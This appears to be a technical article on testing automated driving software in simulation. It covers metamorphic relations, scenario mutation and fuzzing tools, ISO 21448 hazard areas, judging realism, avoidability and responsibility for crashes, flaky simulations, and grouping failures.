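A violation is evidence of a fault only if the relation is true, and some published relations are doubtful. One relation used with both CoCoMEGA and CoCoMagic is that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle is made larger. Suppose a car 2 m wide passes an obstacle in the middle of its lane and leaves a gap of 0.5 m. The car has to move 2 m sideways if the obstacle is 1 m wide, but 2.5 m if it is 2 m wide.

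For a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase that makes this move smoothly over 20 m, the largest front-wheel angle rises from about 4.9° to 6.1°. If the one-degree tolerance applies to this angle, the correct manoeuvre violates the relation. A car that kept its steering unchanged would satisfy the relation but leave no gap.

Another relation expects the same steering when the ego vehicle starts from a different position. In the 2025 paper, Yousefizadeh and colleagues give starting in another lane as an example. From there, the obstacle may no longer be in the way, so the car would have no reason to swerve. The relation could hold for a shift of a few centimetres, but it needs a limit on the size of the shift.

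The relations about slowing down have gaps too. A pedestrian at the roadside may be a good reason to slow from 50 km/h to 40, but few drivers already moving at 10 km/h in a queue would slow to 8. These relations need a precondition, such as a minimum speed in the seed.

A guided search makes such errors more harmful because it looks for the largest violations, and a bad relation may produce these where correct driving departs furthest from the relation. A search based on the obstacle relation could favour ever wider obstacles, and the number of violations would rise without revealing anything about the driving system.

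Yousefizadeh and colleagues recognise that incorrect or overly strict relations can produce false results. They took their relations from published work and adjusted the thresholds in a pilot experiment. They also argue that a relation needn't be perfect to be useful, since an imperfect one can still reveal undesirable behaviour. This argument is fair if a person reviews the violations afterwards, but weaker when the result is a count, because the count then includes violations where the driving was correct.

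Finding good relations still takes much expert work, and automating it is an open problem, according to the 2024 paper. One easy check is to test a relation on a simple reference driver that has perfect information and brakes by the stopping-distance formula. If this driver violates the relation, the relation is probably missing a condition.

### Bad driving that satisfies a relation

A system can also satisfy a sensible relation while driving badly in both runs. Suppose it approaches the pedestrian at 80 km/h by day and 60 km/h at night. Its speed is 25% lower at night, so it satisfies the 20% rule. But even from 60 km/h on a dry road, with a half-second delay, it needs 26 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian in both runs.

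Invariance relations have the same weakness. A system that cannot detect pedestrians at all behaves the same whether a pedestrian's coat is red or blue, so it always satisfies the relation, and comparing the two runs never reveals the fault.

The simplest safeguard is to start from a seed that the system handles well. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that the path in each seed was the best one, and the DriveFuzz researchers kept a seed only if the system completed it without a fault. CoCoMEGA creates new seeds during its search, which covers far more situations but makes checking each seed by hand impractical.

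A mutated run that passes an invariance relation is sure to be safe only if the tolerance is smaller than the seed run's margin of safety. If the car stops 5.8 m short in the seed run and the stopping point may move by 1 m, every mutated run that passes ends with at least 4.8 m to spare. If the car stops only half a metre short, with the same tolerance, a mutated run can end in a collision and still pass.

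Relations with a direction don't provide this protection. A car that stops safely from 50 km/h on the dry road and slows to 40 km/h on a slippery one satisfies the 20% rule, but at a friction coefficient of 0.3 it still can't stop within 25 m. So besides comparing the two runs, testers need to check each one for collisions and set aside those that no system could have avoided.

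## What makes a situation unexpected

Metamorphic relations suit changes whose effect on good driving a tester can predict. Testers also want to find situations that the developers did not foresee. They call these "unexpected", but the word can mean at least four things:

- The situation is outside the operational design domain.
- It is rare in traffic or in the training data.
- The specification contains no required behaviour for it.
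- It contradicts what the driving system itself predicted.

### Four situations compared

Suppose a developer's driving system has a domain of city streets in daylight, dry or wet, at up to 60 km/h. The specification covers vehicles, pedestrians, stationary obstacles and signals showing red, yellow or green. It also requires the car to stay parked in freezing weather. The training recordings come from a mild city and happen to include a week of power cuts.

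| Situation | Outside the domain | Rare in the training data | Absent from the specification | Contrary to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mattress lies in the lane | No | Yes | No | No |
| A traffic signal is dark | No | No | Yes | No |
| A pedestrian turns back halfway across | No | No | No | Yes |
| Black ice covers the road | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The mattress counts as a stationary obstacle, so the specification covers it, and a system would be right to predict that it will stay still. But the detector's training data may not include a mattress on a road.

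In the dark signal case, the system has plenty of examples to learn from, but the developer never decided what the car should do. A network that copies human drivers may handle the junction well or badly, and a tester has no requirement to check its behavior against.

Pedestrians turn back every day, and any sensible specification requires the car to avoid them. Turning back becomes dangerous when the planner has already released the brake because it predicted a clear lane.

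Black ice is outside the domain, but the specification covers it by requiring the car to stay parked in freezing weather. If the car encounters ice anyway, its predicted deceleration is almost 8 m/s², but it barely slows.

Small changes to a scenario can change the ways in which it is unexpected. A mattress lying on the road is rare, but one that falls off the van ahead also contradicts the system's prediction. Situations that are rare in traffic can also be common in the training data, since a developer can stage a thousand recordings of mattresses.

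Some tools detect only unexpected situations that are rare. Fraunhofer IESE's *Automating Vehicle Validation with AutoTestReduction* describes a system that groups recorded traffic by similarity and treats a recording outside every group as a new case. Su, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation*, likewise look for driving data that doesn't match its neighbours. Both methods should find rare situations, but they could easily miss the pedestrian who turns back, because such recordings are common.

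Su and colleagues also list vehicle faults among the reasons a vehicle may leave its domain. A car with a blocked camera can therefore be outside its domain on a street where it drove normally a minute earlier. A mutation operator that changes only the street would never test this.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the older ISO 26262, which covers faults and assumes that a vehicle built exactly to its specification is safe. This assumption can fail because the specification leaves out a condition, such as a damaged road sign, or because a learned component performs poorly in a condition that the specification covers.

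ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas:

| | The system behaves safely | The system behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" refers to what the developers know, not to what the software was trained on. A network may have been trained on thousands of pedestrians who turned back, and its developers may still not know that it releases the brake too early for them. That scenario is in area 3, the unknown hazardous area, even though it is common.

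When a test exposes the problem, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, but the car is not yet any safer. The developer can then correct the software, which moves the scenario to area 1, or restrict the domain so that the car should no longer encounter it. If the system passes a test, the scenario moves from area 4 to area 1.

When a mutated scenario ends in a crash, only that scenario becomes known, out of infinitely many possible ones. To make a whole group of scenarios known, the developer has to find the triggering condition, which is the feature of the scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour. For example, finding that the detector misses red objects covers every pedestrian in a red coat, whereas recording that the car hit a particular pedestrian at 25 m covers only that case.

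Several steps may separate the trigger from the crash. In an example from the review by Zhang and colleagues, sudden glare makes the camera miss the vehicle ahead for one frame. The tracking stage will very likely compensate for the missed detection. Even if it doesn't, harm follows only when the situation is already dangerous, such as when the two vehicles are close together on a motorway. A mutation that adds only glare may therefore fail to reveal a hazard that would appear if the vehicles were also close together.

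Knowledge of which scenarios are hazardous also goes out of date. After retraining, a scenario that the system used to handle may become hazardous without anyone noticing, so the developer has to run the old tests again.

### Stacked changes and relaxed traffic rules

Combining mutation operators is the simplest way to make a rare scenario. Suppose heavy rain, a low sun, a slippery patch and a running child each occur independently in 5% of drives. All four would occur together in about one drive in 160,000, but a tester can put them into every run. The figure only illustrates how quickly combinations become rare as conditions are added, because real conditions are not independent. Rain and slippery roads, for example, tend to occur together.

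Letting other road users break traffic rules mainly produces behaviour that contradicts the system's predictions. A predictor trained on mostly lawful traffic will tend to predict that a car will stop at a red light, so an operator that makes the car run the light tests how the system handles a wrong prediction. DriveFuzz uses reckless road users for the same purpose.

Zhang and colleagues consider the amount of misbehaviour a system must tolerate to be part of its domain. The system is at fault if another driver makes a tolerable mistake and harm results. A mistake beyond what the domain allows puts the car outside its domain. They know of no method for defining a domain completely, so the boundary between the two cases is vague. The crudest cases are easier to settle. For example, testers learn little about the driving system when a scripted car that cannot brake hits the ego vehicle from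 behind.

Random stacking produces many scenarios in which nothing happens, so most tools guide the search. *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for ADS* explains that these tools score each scenario with a fitness function and create new scenarios from the ones most likely to cause a violation. In the pedestrian seed, a mutation would score higher if the car then stopped 3 m short than if it stopped 6 m short. Pham and colleagues guide their search by the obstacles that Apollo's perception stage fails to detect.

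A score can also reward novelty, meaning distance from scenarios already tried or from the training data. This can lead to scenarios that are strange but harmless, whereas a search for danger tends to keep finding the same kind of crash.

### Metamorphic fuzz testing

*Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Han and Zhou, 2020) presents a method that goes further than most tools by giving up physical realism. The first stage generates scenarios in which the virtual scene refreshes frequently, so obstacles can suddenly appear in front of the car or vanish. The second stage uses metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms.

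DriveFuzz deliberately rules out such sudden appearances. Real pedestrians don't appear from nowhere, but a planner can receive much the same information on a real road. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the sensors pick them up suddenly. If the detector then loses the pedestrian for two frames, the planner's record shows an object that vanished and came back.

The second stage is needed because many of the resulting collisions are unavoidable. For example, the car in the pedestrian seed cannot stop in time if the pedestrian appears only 10 m ahead. A suitable relation here would be that the outcome should not get worse when the pedestrian appears further away.

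| Pedestrian appears at 22 m | Pedestrian appears at 30 m | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | Car stops | Satisfied |
| Collision | Car stops | Satisfied |
| Car stops | Collision | Violated |
| Collision | Collision | Satisfied |

The third row is strong evidence of a fault because the car failed when it had more room. In the last row, the car satisfies the relation even though it fails in both runs, so the tester also needs to check whether a collision was avoidable, as it clearly was from 30 m.

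Han and Zhou recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7% on Apollo. They reported some of the failures to the Apollo team, which confirmed them. The scenes were deliberately artificial, so the rate does not show how often Apollo would fail in traffic. The confirmed failures do show that a tester can find faults using scenes that could never occur as simulated.

Han's later thesis, *Testing and Understanding the Robustness of Autonomous Driving Software* (2023), classes the method as robustness testing, which checks that a system doesn't behave badly when its input is invalid or unexpected. Han cautions that driving systems are so complex that surprising behaviour may be deliberate, and the tester may not understand the design. He therefore also treats relations as hypotheses about how the system works, an approach called metamorphic exploration.

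In *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) applied metamorphic exploration to Apollo. Violated hypotheses either exposed faults or led to a better understanding of the software. Zhang also used metamorphic testing on simulators and found bugs in CARLA and in a simulator from the car maker NIO, so a surprising run may come from the simulator rather than the driving system.

### Foresee and the search around near misses

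Most mutation tools change a scenario at its start and then wait to see what happens. A small change at the start may have no effect by the time the dangerous moment arrives. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead begin with a completed run in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Their tool, Foresee, has three stages:

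1. A forecaster finds vehicles that came within 10 m of the ego vehicle and pedestrians who came within 50 m. It checks whether they crossed the ego vehicle's path. If they did not, it slightly alters the ego vehicle's recorded speed and rate of turn and checks whether any altered path passes within 2 m of them. It then ranks the moments by risk.
2. A clipper turns each of the riskiest moments into a short scenario, which starts 3 or 5 seconds before the moment and ends the same time after it.
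3. A mutator makes four variants of each clip. It either swaps a nearby road user for a similar one, such as a faster car, or gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle.

The researchers tested InterFuser and Transfuser in CARLA. From 120 routes, they discarded those on which the system already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. For comparison, they replaced the forecaster with random choice or SelfOracle, which uses a network trained to reconstruct ordinary camera images and marks a moment as risky when the reconstruction is poor. SelfOracle therefore searches for images unlike its training data, while Foresee searches for road users who came dangerously close.

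With 10-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average numbers of collisions over three repeats were:

| How the tool chose the moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee's forecaster | 94 | 28 | 122 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 | 88 |
| Random choice | 33 | 21 | 53 |

Physical closeness was clearly a better guide than unfamiliar images for InterFuser. The three methods differed much less for Transfuser, where the researchers calculated only a very small effect compared with random choice.

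Naziri and Stocco report a 34% failure rate for InterFuser, based on 94 collisions at 274 risky moments. Each moment had four variants, so only about one run in 12 ended in a collision.

Foresee also missed many failures. On InterFuser, an exhaustive search that made a clip around every second of every route found 233 collisions, and Foresee found about 40% as many. But Foresee took 6.4 hours, finding 14.6 collisions an hour, while the exhaustive search took 66.5 hours and found 3.5 an hour. A tester with limited computing time would still choose Foresee, though its results are not a complete list of failures.

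To restore a clipped scene, Foresee saves the position, direction and model of each nearby road user and the position of the ego vehicle, but the researchers do not list speeds. This makes the collisions harder to interpret. If a car that was moving at 50 km/h restarts from rest, the clip no longer reproduces the near miss, and the restart itself could cause or prevent a collision. Running every clip once without a mutation would show how much of the effect comes from the mutation.

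In one experiment, the researchers changed only the weather, adding heavy rain, cloud and fog. Both systems drove more slowly, as a metamorphic relation for bad weather would require, but the runs still produced 46 collisions, 34 of them with vehicles at the side. They attribute some of the other collisions, in which a vehicle hit the car from behind, to the car driving too slowly in risky situations.

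Foresee also found failures in runs where DriveFuzz had found none. Two rounds of DriveFuzz produced 33 failures on InterFuser, and Foresee added 31. On Transfuser, DriveFuzz produced 37 and Foresee added 17. The comparison shows that the tools find different failures, but two rounds give DriveFuzz little time to improve its scenarios, and it might have found the ones Foresee added if it had run longer.

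In 144 tests on Apollo 8, Foresee produced 25 collisions and five runs in which the car got stuck. When another vehicle edged into the lane, the planner swerved sharply, the controller overcorrected from side to side, and the car could drift off the road into a wall or pole. A tester looking only for exotic objects would probably have missed this failure, because Apollo's own reaction to an ordinary traffic event caused the crash.

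### From conflicts to collisions

Foresee needs a near miss to start from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, argue that searches guided by closeness to a crash keep finding the same kinds of crash. In their tests, the older tool AV-Fuzzer found 302 collisions of only five types.

Their alternative begins with conflicts, which are more common than near misses. Two vehicles are in conflict when they reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other. If the gap is more than 3 seconds but at most 15, they have a spatial conflict, and the tool tries to shorten the gap.

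The search alternates between two stages. In the first, a genetic algorithm looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. If the other vehicle reaches the shared place too late, a mutation raises its speed by 1 m/s for the whole approach, or lowers it by the same amount if the vehicle arrives too early. After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage.

The second stage changes speeds just before a conflict. For example, it can make a vehicle lose 2 to 6 m/s in the last second before the shared place. It keeps the scenarios with the highest score on

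$$F=(T-\bar{g})+(T-g_{min})$$

where ḡ is the average time gap over all the conflicts, g_min is the smallest gap, and T is the 3-second limit. Two conflicts with gaps of 1 and 2 seconds score 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. Shortening the first gap to half a second raises the score to 1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25. The smallest gap counts twice, so the search concentrates on the most dangerous conflict without ignoring the others.

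Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two other vehicles. Each method had 1,600 simulations, and the table gives averages over three repeats.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Simulations before the first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |

The researchers claim to have found twice as much variety as existing tools, but this is true only in comparison with AV-Fuzzer. MOSAT, which mutates whole groups of actions at once, found nine types, two fewer than the researchers did, and reached its first collision sooner. With three repeats, that difference of two types is suggestive at best.

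In two further tests, searching for conflicts first and mutating them deliberately both seemed to add to the variety. Without the first stage, the method found seven types instead of 11. When the researchers also replaced the targeted changes of speed with random ones, it found four.

### The limit set by the operators

Each of the other vehicles in this search has a speed for every second and one of three actions: drive straight on, change to the left lane or change to the right lane. No sequence of these can produce black ice, a mattress or a dark signal. The scenarios also can't include a pedestrian who turns back, because the format has no pedestrians.

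Every mutation tool has a limit of this kind. If a scenario has n fields, and Vᵢ is the set of values that field i can take, then any number of mutations leads to a scenario in

$$V_1\times V_2\times\dots\times V_n$$

Stacking more operators explores this set more thoroughly but never leaves it. Operators recombine what their author made changeable.

Txt2Sce can set traffic lights only to green, yellow or red, although CARLA also has an "off" state. A programmer could add that state in minutes, but the hard part is thinking of a situation that calls for it, such as a power cut.

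A limited set of changes can still reveal unknown hazards, because the person who chooses the values doesn't foresee how the driving system will react. DriveFuzz can add slippery patches, but its designers did not have to predict that Behavior Agent would shoot forwards when its tyres gripped again. Mutation can therefore find unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3 in ISO 21448) within the set, but not those that depend on a field the set leaves out.

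### Language models and generative simulators

One reply is that language models can draw on accident reports and traffic laws, which cover far more than any programmer would list. Legend, another tool in the tests by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to turn accident reports into logical scenarios and then searches those. In runs on a whole city map, Legend found 11 types of collision on average, and the two-stage search found 13 from random starting points. Legend reached its first collision after 11 simulations, compared with 20 for the two-stage search.

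This comparison gives little support to the idea that reports lead to more varied failures, but it may understate the reports' value. Chen and colleagues defined failure types by how the vehicles moved, so hitting a mattress and hitting a stationary car could count as the same type. They also acknowledge that Legend might do better with more varied reports.

*AutoMT* (2025) uses language-model agents to derive metamorphic relations from traffic rules. This could fill gaps in a specification, since traffic laws often cover dark signals, which a developer might forget. Three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule, but this doesn't show whether the change is new. The changes in the experiments include adding vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signals or signs, and switching to rain, snow or night. Most existing tools could already make several of these changes.

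Part of the difficulty is that a language model's ideas still have to be written in the simulator's format, and any detail the format cannot express is lost before the run begins. For example, an accident report may mention a mattress sliding along the road in the wind, but Txt2Sce has to describe it with 13 basic actions and a list of available objects.

Generative simulators avoid much of this problem because they produce sensor data directly, without a fixed catalogue of objects. In February 2026, Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, announced such a simulator, the Waymo World Model. Its examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. These scenes go well beyond what the mutation tools described here can produce, though they were demonstrations, not confirmed failures.

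A person or program still has to ask a generative simulator for a rare object such as an elephant. A generated scene may also be a poor test of black ice, because the test depends on how the car moves, and a realistic image of the road doesn't guarantee the right friction. Generative simulators therefore probably help most with rare things that a car has to see. A tester would do better to test grip with an ordinary physics model that has a friction parameter.

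Recordings from vehicles in service can supply cases that no tester specified. The system described by Fraunhofer IESE is meant to find new situations while vehicles are driving, and a tester could use these as seeds for mutation. Testers can extend the set of changes this way only after a vehicle has encountered the new situation.

### Two events on the road

In May 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles after an April crash in Las Vegas. Another car had approached the road slowly from the side and then stopped. The robotaxi had predicted that the car would keep going, and braked too late to avoid it.

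The event was unexpected only because it contradicted the system's prediction, like the pedestrian who turns back. A traffic-event operator could produce it by changing the other car's last action from "enter the road" to "stop at the edge". The braking mutation used by Chen and colleagues makes almost this change if the scenario already contains a vehicle coming from the side. No new kind of operator was needed to generate the scenario, though a search might not have found it in time.

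On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco left many traffic signals dark, and Waymo vehicles stopped in the streets and held up traffic. According to Waymo, its system treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a vehicle sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers were delayed.

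The system would probably have passed a test in which a mutation operator switched off one traffic signal, because the specification covered dark signals and the system usually handled them. To reproduce the failure, a tester would need a field for how long a vehicle waits for an answer from remote staff, which most scenario formats lack. A mutation could then raise that wait from a few seconds to several minutes. Reproducing the cause of the delay would require simulating many vehicles that share the same staff, but the tools described here test one ego vehicle at a time.

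## Judging and grouping the failures found

A mutation tool may report 300 collisions but reveal fewer than 300 faults in the driving system. Some of the collisions may depend on events that could never happen on a road, others may be caused by another driver, and dozens may result from the same mistake. Testers therefore have to judge each failure and then group the valid ones.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h on a dry city road. A mutation adds a van that cuts in from the next lane at 30 km/h, and the ego vehicle hits it from behind. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether a van could move like that, whether a driver could have avoided the crash, which vehicle caused it, and whether it happens again when the tester repeats the run.

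### Realism

A tool can check the scenario file for errors such as overlapping vehicles before the run, but a vehicle's actual motion appears only in the record of the run. At 20 steps a second, a van travelling at 30 km/h moves 0.42 m per step. If the record shows it jumping 4 m between two steps, it briefly travelled at 288 km/h, and the tester can dismiss any resulting crash as unrealistic.

Most cases are less clear. In *DynNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) expect a driving system to cope with road users who break the rules, but not with vehicles that appear in unreasonable places or change speed abruptly and extremely. Their tool, also called DynNPC, limits the other vehicles' acceleration and braking to 8 m/s² to match Apollo's own settings. This limit is sensible for emergency braking but generous for acceleration, because a car accelerating at that rate would reach 100 km/h in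 3.5 seconds.

A scenario can also be possible but extremely rare. Rarity may justify fixing the failure later, but not discarding it, since testers often use mutation to find rare situations.

### Unrealistic scenarios as robustness tests

A good argument for keeping some impossible scenarios is that a crash in one can expose a programming error that a realistic scenario would also trigger. Han and Zhou made obstacles appear from nowhere, and the Apollo team still confirmed some of the resulting failures. A strict rule on realism can also exclude real cases, such as the driver standing beside a broken-down car.

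The main argument against keeping failures from impossible scenarios is the time engineers have to spend investigating each crash. A guided search can produce a great many of these crashes, because an impossible manoeuvre is often the easiest way to cause a collision. Fixing such a failure can also make the car worse. If developers tune a planner to brake hard for anything that appears for a single frame, the car will also brake for false detections, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

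A tester can often decide how to classify a failure from an unrealistic scenario by looking for a realistic scenario that causes the same failure. If the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian who materialises 22 m ahead, the tester can add a parked van and have the pedestrian step out from behind it. If the vehicle still crashes for the same reason, the failure can be grouped with the ordinary ones. If it doesn't, the original scenario can go on a separate list of robustness tests. This works best for hand-written software, where an engineer can trace both crashes to the same condition in the code. In a learned component, an error on a scene unlike any real traffic is much weaker evidence of errors on ordinary scenes.

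### Avoidability

A crash can be realistic and still impossible to avoid. In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle closes on the van at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. If the van holds its speed, the ego vehicle needs a gap of

$$d=\Delta v\,\tau+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}$$

where Δv is the difference in speed, τ the delay before the brakes take effect and b the deceleration, here 7.85 m/s².

| Delay | Gap needed |
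|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 4.7 m |
| 1 s | 7.5 m |

If the van enters 1.5 m ahead, braking can't prevent the crash, although the ego vehicle might still be able to steer round the van. If it enters 6 m ahead, a system with a half-second delay avoids the crash, but a driver with a one-second delay doesn't. The tester therefore has to choose a reference driver before judging whether any driver could have avoided the crash. A tester who chooses a slow driver will excuse too many failures, while one who chooses a driver with no delay will blame the system for crashes that no real system could avoid.

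The result also depends on when the reference driver starts to react. Suppose the van indicates for two seconds before it moves. A driver who eases off during that time, decelerating at 1.5 m/s², slows by about 11 km/h, and the gap needed with a one-second delay falls from 7.5 m to 3 m. A tester who starts the calculation when the van crosses the lane marking would miss this reduction.

### Responsibility and DynNPC

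Most mutation tools fix the other vehicles' behaviour before the run starts. Lu and colleagues argue that this produces many crashes for which the ego vehicle isn't to blame, because the other vehicles can't respond to what it does. A scripted car may hit the ego vehicle from behind while it waits, cut in with almost no gap, or speed through a red light. They cite an earlier study in which 240 hours of testing produced 1,109 violations, all of which the researchers traced to other vehicles.

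DynNPC instead chooses the other vehicles' manoeuvres while the simulation is running. A genetic algorithm sets the initial conditions, and each vehicle then yields, overtakes or drives aggressively within fixed limits:

- It can slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if it is at least 30 m ahead.
- If it is behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, it can't accelerate to a higher speed than the ego vehicle's.
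- Before changing lanes, it must indicate and leave a safe distance, and it can't cross a solid line.
- It must obey traffic lights.

Lu and colleagues compared DynNPC with four other tools on Apollo 8.0. They used two automatic diagnosis tools (one based on a language model) and their own checks to decide which violations the ego vehicle had caused. The violations included collisions, crossing forbidden lines, running red lights and failing to reach the destination. The table gives averages over five 12-hour runs.

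| Tool | Violations, straight road | Caused by the ego vehicle | Violations, crossroad | Caused by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 (15%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 (17%) | 112.4 | 15.2 (14%) |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 (49%) | 104.0 | 33.4 (32%) |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 (74%) | 84.8 | 47.4 (56%) |
| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 (81%) | 85.0 | 69.8 (82%) |

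On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer found the most violations, but it ranked fourth of five tools once the researchers removed violations that other vehicles had caused. Raw violation counts are therefore a poor way to compare tools.

Almost a fifth of the violations found with DynNPC were still not the ego vehicle's fault. Many came from lane changes that satisfied the 30 m rule but left too little time to brake. A larger minimum distance reduces such cases but makes the other vehicles more cautious, so the tests become easier.

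The limits also exclude some useful tests. Because every vehicle obeys the traffic lights, DynNPC can't test whether the ego vehicle brakes for a driver who runs a red light in plain view. The other driver would be at fault in such a crash, but a good system would avoid it. Responsibility and avoidability can differ in the opposite direction too:

| | Avoidable once the danger appeared | Unavoidable by then |
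|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle drove wrongly | It runs a red light and hits a crossing car. | It drives too fast on an icy road and can't stop when a pedestrian steps out. |
| Another road user drove wrongly | A car runs a red light in plain view and the ego vehicle doesn't slow down. | A car hits the ego vehicle from behind while it waits at a red light. |

The crash in the bottom right corner is the only one from which the developer learns nothing about the driving system. A tester who judged only by responsibility would also discard the crash on the bottom left, and a tester who judged only by whether the crash could have been avoided at the last moment would also discard the one on the top right.

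Legal rules can also be misleading. Lu and colleagues cite US model traffic law, which generally holds the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision. But a driving system can cause such a collision by braking sharply for a shadow, and some of the cars that Foresee tested were hit from behind while driving too slowly.

### Flaky simulation

A crash may also fail to recur. A test is flaky if the same software in the same scenario gives different results from one run to the next. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran an end-to-end driving system, TransFuser++, ten times through each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The results varied in 96 scenarios, or 43.6%. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, with a different driving system, they varied in three of 1,000 scenarios.

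Osikowicz and colleagues called a CARLA scenario flaky if the number of violations of any kind changed between runs. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others therefore counts as flaky, although the car fails every time. The share of scenarios that switched between passing and failing could be well below the 43.6% counted as flaky.

The violations that varied most were collisions with vehicles and driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic. Collisions with pedestrians hardly varied on average, but this may be partly because many scenarios contained no pedestrians. In one of the flakiest scenarios, another car cut in on a motorway. It sometimes got ahead of the ego vehicle first, which led to a severe crash, and sometimes stayed slightly behind, which led to a mild one. Ten runs produced six different sets of violations.

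The researchers also compared the sensor data and driving commands step by step. All 220 CARLA scenarios differed between runs, and in 217 the difference appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that it comes from how the simulator sets up the scene. After 12 seconds, the average similarity score was below 10%. Even small differences can produce a score this low, because it multiplies together the similarities of about 480 observations and commands. If each pair were 99.5% similar, the product would be about 9%.

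Small differences can have several sources. Parts of the simulator run at the same time and may finish in a different order, rounding errors can grow, and some programs use the computer's clock instead of simulated time. CARLA 0.9.15, the version in the study, also has a known problem in its collision detection. Fixing the random seed isn't enough to prevent these differences. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes CARLA results as unrepeatable even with a fixed traffic seed, and therefore treats one run as a single sample.

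Other studies found quite different rates of flakiness. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded between 1% and 5% of its tests as flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 658 scenarios in which Apollo had crashed and repeated each one nine times. Each round reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471, or 72%, recurred in all nine.

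### How many times to repeat a run

Discarding every crash that doesn't recur would throw away real faults. In one of Huai and colleagues' examples, Apollo sometimes turned left from a lane meant for driving straight on and hit a car waiting at the lights. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

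A crash in one drive out of five (p = 0.2) would be a serious fault, yet three more runs would reveal it only 49% of the time. The tester would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Repeated runs matter for the seed scenario as well as the mutated one. If the car crashes in six of ten mutated runs and five of ten seed runs, there is little reason to blame the mutation. A search that scores each scenario on a single run may also keep a scenario because of one unlucky result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky simulations were common and could change the results of randomised test searches.

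DeFT reproduces planning faults without rerunning the simulator. Apollo's planner returns the same plan whenever it receives the same input, so variation between runs comes from its inputs and their timing. DeFT records the messages between Apollo's modules during the original crash. From these it works out which route, vehicle position, traffic-light states and predicted paths the planner was using at each moment, and feeds them to the planner again in the same order. The faulty plan reappeared for all 658 collisions in every repeat.

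This gives the developer a stable case to debug, but the replay doesn't show how often traffic will produce that input. DeFT's test also passes once the planner stops returning a plan close to the old faulty one. The new plan could be just as dangerous, so the developer still needs to simulate the repaired system.

Testers can also run a scenario in more than one simulator. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), results on which two simulators agree should be less flaky than those on which they disagree. A crash that occurs in both is worth investigating early, but a crash that occurs in only one may still come from a fault in the driving system, because the other simulator may not reproduce the condition that triggers the fault.

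### Counting distinct failures

After the tester removes the crashes that don't count, many of the rest may be repeats. Grouping them by the oracle's label, such as "collision", is too coarse, because it combines failures that need different repairs. For example, a car might hit a van because its detector missed the van or because it braked too gently. Treating every run as a separate failure is too fine, because repeating a crash with a van of a different colour would add another failure.

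Lu and colleagues use a combination of features. They count two failures as the same if:

- the violation is of the same type
- the same number of other vehicles took part, with similar manoeuvres
- diagnosis points to the same faulty module or cause

On the straight road, this reduced DynNPC's 153 failures caused by the ego vehicle to about 12 patterns, and BehAVExplor's 76 to about 10. DynNPC found twice as many such failures but only 16% more patterns. Its lead in patterns was larger at the crossroad, with 7.2 against 4.4.

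Even these patterns can share a fault. In four of the 12 kinds of collision that DynNPC found across both roads, Apollo marked a slow-moving vehicle as one it could ignore. The four count separately because the vehicles were making different turns or merging. A tester interested in the variety of dangerous situations would want all four, but a developer might be able to fix them with one repair.

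### Equivalence by mechanism in Bug2Scenario

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, define sameness by the mechanism of the failure. Let M(s) be the chain of interactions through which a particular system fails in scenario s. For scenarios in which it does fail, the definition amounts to

$$s\sim t\iff M(s)=M(t)$$

Whether two scenarios fail in the same way depends on the software as well as the driving task, unlike equivalence by required behaviour, which depends only on the task. After a software update, two scenarios that used to fail in the same way may fail differently or not at all.

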